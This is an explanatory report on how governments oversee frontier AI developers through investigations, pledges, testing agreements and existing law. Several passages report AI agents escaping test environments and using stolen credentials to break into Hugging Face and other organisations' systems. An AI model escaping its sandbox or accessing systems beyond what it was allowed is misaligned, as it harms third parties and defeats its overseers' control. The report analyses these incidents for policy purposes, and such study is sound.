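# How governments oversee frontier AI developers: regulators, agreements with companies, and public warnings

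## What governments can do without passing a new law

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A single general-purpose model can write prose and software, analyse documents and carry out long jobs on a computer, and many different products can run on it. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies sometimes called "frontier labs", and Meta and xAI build models of the same kind.

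The US Congress has passed no law written specifically for frontier AI developers, although California, New York and the European Union have. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes a federal approach that relies on voluntary testing, partnerships with companies and the existing powers of agencies.

Oversight requires the state to learn what a developer is doing, judge whether the risks are acceptable, and be able to change what the developer does if they are not. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) divides the work into five tasks: detecting bad behaviour, developing tools to respond to it, using them, assessing whether they worked, and modifying them. The last four depend on detection. The paper's example is British sea fishing, where boats move around and inspections at sea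 are expensive, so the quota system relied on crews to report their own catches. Under-reporting was extensive, and because the number of undetected violations was unknown, nobody could tell whether enforcement worked.

### Why the state knows so little

Officials who oversee frontier developers know least about the models that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what happens when a developer gives a model to its own staff without selling it to anyone. Such models often run with fewer safeguards. Some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and some can read the company's private code or start training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user complaints, researchers' tests, press reports and rivals' scrutiny, but they learn about an internal model only if the company chooses to share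 information.

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at reactor sites with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must send their trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing starts. For AI, they describe a circular problem in which regulators need information from developers to oversee them, but developers would have to provide it only if that oversight already existed. One bill in Congress would let officials demand a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

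Sometimes a developer does not know what its own models have done. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. A rule that applied only once a model went on sale would not have covered the research system.

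Oversight is also harder because a company can continuously retrain an internal model and change what it is connected to, so an assessment may describe a system that no longer exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, groups these problems under an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may pick measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for good evidence, they may not get it until an accident happens.

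### The instruments, sorted

A government has more tools for acting without a new law than one might expect. They differ in which of the three tasks they serve and in what gives them force.

| Instrument | Task it mainly serves | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation by an existing regulator | Learn, and sometimes change | Existing statute |
| Safety pledge by companies | Change | Persuasion |
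| Access agreement for testing models | Learn and judge | Contract, or a looser memorandum |
| Government review before release | Learn and judge | Persuasion, under a presidential order |
| Export controls | Change | Existing statute |
| Government purchasing | Change | Spending and contract |
| Expert testing body | Judge | Spending |
| Public warning | Change, through the people who hear it | Official speech |

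Some of these instruments sound more binding than they are. An access agreement is a negotiated document that lets a government body test a company's models, often before release. The Commerce Department calls its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Parties do not usually go to court over a memorandum, as they might over a contract.

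The table also shows that the tools that give officials access to a model mostly depend on the company's consent, while those that can force a change mostly rest on statutes written for other purposes. A company that gives testers access may therefore worry about how another part of the government will use the results. The Congressional Research Service hints at this concern when it warns that firms joining the US review could face more probing questions about how they design and train their models.

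### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of how to combine gentle and harsh tools is in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The book tried to settle a long dispute between people who thought companies obey only under threat and people who thought persuasion works better. It proposed an enforcement pyramid with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its revocation. A regulator starts at the base, moves up when the company fails to respond and moves back down when the company reforms.

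*Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) explains why regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. Talking is enough for a company that means well. A company that weighs penalties against gains will comply once the penalty is larger. No fine will improve a company whose managers lack the competence to comply, so the regulator has to take away its licence. Starting softly also makes tougher action look fair later, which raises compliance. It saves money too, because most firms will correct themselves if they can see the tougher steps ahead, and a small agency can then concentrate on the few that refuse. The approach depends on having a severe final penalty, which Braithwaite calls a "big stick" and concedes is expensive.

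The US government oversees frontier AI mostly through voluntary cooperation and improvises when it uses compulsion. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) asks companies to submit models for review but disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, so it creates no licence that officials could suspend. The government can still compel companies through export controls, which forced Anthropic to suspend two models that same month. But Nolan describes a government that restricted models with few rules and little transparency, which makes it hard for companies to adjust their conduct because they cannot see what steps the government might take.

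Baldwin and Black argue that where the risk is catastrophic, escalating one step at a time may be too slow, and the regulator may need to start with its strongest measures. Braithwaite disagrees. He would normally begin with dialogue even when a nuclear plant breaks safety rules, and would skip it only for compelling reasons. His example supports him less than it seems to, because a reactor operator already has a licence and inspectors on site, so the regulator can see what the plant is doing while they talk. A frontier developer's most capable systems may be invisible from outside, so Baldwin and Black probably have the better argument there, at least for irreversible harms.

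They also note that competition often influences a firm's behaviour far more than its regulator does, which seems clearly true of frontier AI.

### Hard law, soft law and co-regulation

Hard law is a set of binding rules with legal consequences for those who break them. Soft law includes pledges, guidance and voluntary standards, which may shape conduct even though no court will enforce them. Six companies signed a set of safety commitments at the White House in September 2026. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the document "morally binding", which is a fair description of soft law.

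Co-regulation falls between self-regulation and direct government regulation. Industry helps write the detailed rules, and a statute gives them legal force. Braithwaite proposed a version called "enforced self-regulation" in 1982. According to a chapter in *Regulatory Theory*, the idea gives businesses a significant role while the state still sets norms, monitors and enforces. The main current example is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Model providers helped draft the code, and those that sign it can use its measures to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI.

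New laws do not by themselves give governments the information they lack. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, cover models that developers use "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper found that neither law defines the word or provides for independent checks on what companies report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments? (2026)* adds that developers still lack a clear list of what to disclose about internal use. Measures that need no new law should therefore be compared with laws as legislatures actually write them.

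### The case for acting without new legislation, and against it

The strongest argument for acting without a new law is speed. In September 2026, state lawmakers wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than government could currently act (New York State Assembly, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI. A president can move much faster than a legislature. Trump declined to sign one draft of the review order on 21 May 2026 and signed an order twelve days later, on 2 June.

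Officials can also redraft a testing agreement when models change, whereas a statute may fix a definition that is out of date within a year. Agreements also give officials access to expertise, most of which is in the companies. Trump defended self-policing on the ground that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. He has a point, since testers learn more from a developer that cooperates. But this also leaves the government relying on the companies it is supposed to check, which is a reason to worry.

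Measures that don't need a new law are flexible, but they are also easy to reverse. President Biden's main order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

The most obvious objection is that companies don't have to comply. The Congressional Research Service warns that the US review will have gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, its criteria cover too few models, or it allows too little time to find the risks. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm.

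Secrecy is a second problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In August 2026, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would share the details of its new review only with selected companies. The following month, advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The theory behind the pyramid supports their request, because a confidential framework keeps third parties out. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that money will capture the regulator when only the state and business are involved, and that some third party has to take part.

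A remaining concern is democratic authority, since no legislature voted on the terms of the review. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. If that is right, companies face compulsion without the published criteria and appeals that a licensing statute would normally contain. The opposite complaint, that nobody has to comply, can also be true, because a government with wide discretion may press hard on one company and leave another alone. Mascini's *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) raises a similar concern about the theory of responsive regulation. It suggests that officials liked the pyramid because it endorsed their professional autonomy, and that scholars who reduced the theory to the pyramid's steps neglected the normative questions about regulating capitalist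 economies.

### The employees who asked for help

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They were particularly concerned about automated AI development, in which models design their successors faster than people can understand or control.

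The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and read the request as preparation for later coordination. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

Developers went to Washington because they compete with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but either loses by cooperating alone. A developer that slows down alone lets a less careful rival take the lead. An outside body could verify that every developer had slowed down and hold them all to the same rules, which a single firm's pledge cannot do.

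The employees' statement, which appealed to the government, is good evidence that people inside the industry think self-restraint is not enough. It is weaker evidence that their companies would accept binding limits, since it commits nobody to any. Five weeks later, the New York lawmakers called on the developers to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves that third parties could verify, because government was moving too slowly.

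### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

The Congressional Research Service gives the dates of most of the US orders, and Kwon and Casper those of the state and European rules.

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make safety pledges at the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- **November 2023:** Britain sets up the body now called the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot block them.
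- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic sign access agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **10 July 2025:** The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- **2 August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect.
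- **29 September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- **May 2026:** CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on review before release.
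- **June 2026:** Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls.
- **28 July 2026:** Employees of frontier developers publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- **4 August 2026:** The White House goes over its review framework with companies and keeps it confidential.
- **29 September 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.
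- **8 November 2026:** PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISI, by now renamed CAISSI, are reporting informally to a White House office.

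## Investigations and inspections by existing regulators

A regulator with statutory authority can investigate a developer without its consent, ordering it to hand over documents and send its executives to testify. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Commission's AI Office both began inquiries after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems.

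The FTC relies on a consumer protection clause that Congress enacted in 1938, while the AI Office enforces the EU AI Act, a law written for AI and passed in 2024. The AI Office's cases therefore show how much more an investigator can do with such a law.

### How the FTC builds a case

The FTC polices American business in general. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

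A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement. The agency must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

An FTC case usually starts quietly, with staff reading complaints and press reports and asking the company for information. To compel answers, the agency sends a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The company can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

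Once the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. Many companies then settle by agreeing to a consent order, in which they typically admit nothing but accept binding duties, often for twenty years. A company that contests the complaint goes to trial, either before an administrative judge inside the agency or in a federal court.

In 2012 the FTC finalised a consent order over charges that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly shared it. Facebook paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. But the order turned a vague statute into a list of specific duties, with penalties for breaking them. Facebook was not penalised until 2019, when the FTC charged it with breaking the order and the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

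### When a broken safety promise counts as deception

Frontier developers publish policies on when they would hold back a model, describe their safety tests in documents that accompany each release, and sign pledges with governments. The FTC can act on these statements if they are deceptive, even though no law required the companies to make them. For example, if a developer told customers that it tests hacking abilities only in sealed environments, while its staff knew that the environments leaked, the FTC could charge it with deception on much the same theory as in the Facebook case. A voluntary commitment may therefore have some legal force, at least once the company repeats it to customers.

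No public FTC case has yet tested this theory on a frontier developer's safety promises, and the theory could fail. Many of the promises are hedged ("we aim to"), and courts tend to treat vague boasts as puffery that no reasonable person relies on. A pledge to the White House may not count as a claim to consumers. The company could also argue that someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework does not care how the developer isolates its internal tests. However, under the 1983 statement the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, which helps it counter that argument.

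A developer that makes no promises can't be accused of breaking them, so an aggressive deception case might lead companies to publish less. The unfairness test fills part of this gap, and it can protect people who never dealt with the company. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness ruling against the operator of Qchex, a website that fraudsters had used to create cheques on strangers' bank accounts. By the same reasoning, the test could protect the victims of an escaped agent, although the FTC would have to explain how a break-in at a company injured consumers.

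### The subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's current inquiry became public at the end of September 2026. Walker (2026) reported it in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public. A spokesperson then confirmed to CBS News that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers.

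On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. These details come from one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The request for marketing materials fits a deception theory well, because investigators would need them to compare what a company told customers with what it did.

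The same source said the FTC would send demands to outside AI organisations later and would compel top executives to testify. Within weeks, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to the Axios article *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, which said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

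Regulators can demand documents early in an investigation, well before they reach any finding. In July 2023, the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for documents about false statements ChatGPT had made about people and about a leak of user data. The FTC is not known to have brought a case as a result.

### What the FTC cannot do

Developers do not need the FTC's permission to train or release a model. The agency sets no tests that a model must pass and cannot block a model's release while it investigates. It can ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that it believes is violating the law or is about to, but it must identify a violation, and building a model that could help someone make a weapon does not by itself violate consumer law.

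The FTC also has less power to recover money than it used to. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the law the agency mainly used to sue in federal court did not let it make companies pay back what they had gained.

The FTC's orders can still dictate what a company does with its technology. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos after misleading them about the feature. In 2023 Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. An order against a frontier developer could plausibly specify how the developer isolates its tests or who audits them.

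The FTC's commissioners can later set aside such orders. In December 2025 they did this with the agency's 2024 order against Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI shows that the same administration is willing to use the statute, but future commissioners may not be.

### The powers of the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act, which the AI Office enforces for general-purpose models, places duties on developers before anything goes wrong. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

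These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. European legislators postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but did not change the date for general-purpose models.

The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. This approach resembles Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the powers escalate.

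Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for misleading answers. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

**Evaluation.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to test the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or to its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft procedural rules that would also have covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts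 them. Of the powers described here, evaluation is the closest to a factory inspection.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk revealed by an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission may make these binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle the same way.

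The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Article 101* applies that ceiling both to refusing to provide information or access and to breaching the main duties. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusals, which does not match the text. When a company refuses, the AI Office is in a stronger position than the FTC, which needs a court order if its demands are ignored.

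### How signing the Code of Practice helps a company show compliance

The Act requires a provider to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, a broad requirement that the Code of Practice spells out in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply until formal European standards exist, while other providers must show it in some other adequate way.

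Companies have practical reasons to sign the Code. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines state that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies should expect to receive more requests for information and to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, while Meta did not.

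Signing the Code gives investigators a more precise standard for judging a company, and it does not give the company immunity. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators check whether companies are keeping the promises they made in the Code. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable.

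This arrangement reverses the incentive that the deception theory creates in the United States, where a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. In Europe, a developer that declines to make promises gets more questions, because the underlying duty still applies to it.

### The inquiries into agents that left their tests

The AI Office gained its powers within weeks of the first incidents. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology firms, complained that Europe had responded with silence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

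On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The Office asked how companies secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, and that the supervisory approach had been very cooperative until then.

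In September the Commission took a harder tone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this threat new in connection with specific incidents.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said a few days earlier that the Office's security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

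These requests are still a preliminary step. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. On 6 December Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU.

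If the Commission opens proceedings, it is unlikely to impose a penalty quickly. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, as the nearest precedent. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, within months of the law's duties taking effect, and first fined the company two years later. Early investigations may still change behaviour, and Christoph believes platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

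The Digital Services Act can also apply directly to generative AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexually explicit images connected with its Grok tool.

### Does the research exemption cover escaped agents?

The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The agents escaped during tests, so on a plain reading the Act may not apply to the escapes.

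Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around when a company puts something on the market. He said that using the Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It has already partly acted on this view. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software package library. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

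The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. The phrase does not clearly cover an accidental escape, even one in which the agents attacked real organisations. The Commission has a better argument, which is that a company must notify it once the company knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to anything before release.

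The answer probably also depends on the model. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research system, the kind of system the exemption seems to describe. The words "prior to" market release give a company much less protection if it is testing a model it already sells in the EU, so the Commission would be wise to start with such a case. The Commission's reading is reasonable for the unreleased system, but the exemption is broad enough that the Court of Justice could reject that reading.

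Even if the Commission wins, some of its remedies would not fit the problem, since a recall does nothing about a model that was never on the market. Pandit points out that a provider can also say it has shut down one model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators consider measures such as restricting internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems, and this would address what went wrong more directly than a market ban.

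### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Data protection authorities were the first regulators to act on generative AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order requiring OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, told people too little about the collection, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false information about people. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

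The Garante then listed the changes OpenAI had to make. The company published clearer privacy notices, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT was available in Italy again by the end of April. The Garante had used a general privacy law to change a leading AI product in about four weeks, and no other investigation described here has done that as quickly.

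In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying it was nearly twenty times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Meanwhile, OpenAI had set up its European base in Ireland, which made the Irish authority the lead regulator for its continuing conduct under the GDPR.

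The emergency order worked because OpenAI was offering a service to people in Italy and the Garante could interrupt it. The Garante used the same power in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. But the changes it won all concerned privacy, information and age checks, and it had no mandate to ask whether a model could break into a computer network.

### China checks services before release

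Under interim measures that took effect in China in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The company applies through a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

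Under a 2024 technical document, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from trying to pass with a model that refuses everything.

Chinese regulators can keep a product off the market without proving that it has harmed anyone, which neither the FTC nor the Garante can do. The system is much weaker as a check on dangerous capabilities. The first category of risk in the 2024 document is content that violates "core socialist values", and a question bank mostly tests what a model will say, so it would not reveal whether an agent can escape from a test environment. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering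 it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal models. The European research exemption may leave a similar gap.

### Is general law enough?

Defenders of existing law have a reasonable case. Breaking into a computer system is illegal whether a person or a company's software does it, and fraud is still illegal when it involves a chatbot. Regulators can apply general statutes to new technology without new legislation, as the Italian case shows. These laws can also help prevent harm, because a company that expects a large penalty has a reason to be careful.

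The objection is that these laws become useful late and cover only certain kinds of harm. The table compares the four regulators on both points.

| Regulator | When it can step in | What it protects against | Does it reach a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Once a company misleads consumers or is likely to injure them | Deception and substantial consumer injury | Only through a misleading claim or an injury to consumers |
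| EU AI Office | From the main training run, in the Commission's view | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Disputed |
| Italian data protection authority | Once a company processes people's personal data | Misuse of personal data | Yes, but only as regards personal data |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Before public release | Mostly forbidden content | No |

The objection is mostly right for the gravest risks. Deterrence depends on the company surviving to pay, the damage being repairable with money, and a regulator finding out. In the summer of 2026, investigators followed up on incidents that companies had disclosed, and they were still reading the replies in December.

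The limits on what existing regulators can investigate may be a more serious problem than the delay. A developer could release a model that is very good at hacking, tell the public so truthfully, and take proper care of personal data. The FTC could punish a developer for lying about such a model, but it has little power to act against one that is honest about it.

A purpose-built statute such as the EU's AI Act works better here because the AI Office can demand that a company reduce a risk before it harms anyone, but officials still have to be willing to use that power. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote that "information requests on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the law, told Soares that the Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources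 and technical expertise to act immediately.

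## Public safety pledges negotiated with companies

A government that has no power to order safety tests can still ask a company to pledge publicly to run them. Such a pledge is soft law, meaning it is not legally binding, so its value depends on what the company hoped to gain by signing and on who checks whether the company keeps it.

### How governments obtain pledges

Officials usually start with a risk that no statute covers. They invite the heads of the leading companies to a meeting, negotiate a text, and publish it with the signatures. Because every company has to sign, the text tends to end up close to what the least willing one will accept. After signing, each company has to write internal rules and assign staff and money to carry out the pledges, mostly out of public view.

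The White House pledge of September 2026 came after AI models escaped from test environments that summer. Anthropic had by then reported four such cases, and Meta had joined OpenAI in disclosing a testing incident of its own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a version of this in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. A faithful copy would therefore be much stronger than a pledge.

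An organization outside government can draft the pledges. In December 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed the ten "Dumfries House Principles", named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had invited them to meet. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the framework over about two months.

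### Why a company signs

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli set out the standard economic account in a 1998 paper on voluntary environmental agreements. In their model, a company and a regulator bargain while a legislature may or may not impose a binding rule. In its simplest form, the company accepts a voluntary measure if

V < p × M

where V is the cost of the voluntary measure, p is the chance that a mandate will arrive if the company refuses, and M is what the mandate would cost it. A voluntary measure can be cheaper than a mandate even when it protects the public equally well, because the company can choose its own methods and nobody has to spend years legislating.

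Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mandate would cost a developer $200 million a year and officials propose a pledge that would cost it $50 million.

| Chance of a mandate | Most the company would spend to avoid it | Does it accept the $50 million pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $80 million | Yes |
| 25% | $50 million | It is indifferent |
| 10% | $20 million | No |

When the chance of a mandate falls to 10%, the company may still offer a weaker pledge costing $15 million, and the government may well accept it. If the mandate would bring the public $500 million in benefits, a 10% chance of it is worth only $50 million, so the government gains by accepting any pledge that delivers more than that. A less likely mandate therefore lowers both what the company will offer and the least the government should accept.

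The simple formula holds only if signing removes the threat of a mandate altogether. If some chance q of a mandate remains after the company signs, the pledge only reduces the risk, and the condition becomes V < (p − q) × M. If the chance is 40% before signing and 30% afterwards, the developer in the example would spend no more than $20 million. Officials can therefore get more from a company by hinting that a pledge will hold off legislation, but the public may then lose the legislation.

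The threat of a federal mandate looked weak in September 2026. Duball describes the pledge as a stopgap while Trump continued to oppose legislation and Congress remained at an impasse. In these conditions, the model predicts a pledge that requires little of companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the document "deliberately light-touch". This matches the prediction but is weak support for the model, because the president wanted a light touch too.

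The model also doesn't easily explain why companies ask for regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "urgent" calls for regulation but no clear set of rules. A company may want a mandate if it also binds a less careful rival, in which case M is partly a benefit. Some competitors have opposed the leaders' proposals, as one would expect if they thought the rules would hurt them more.

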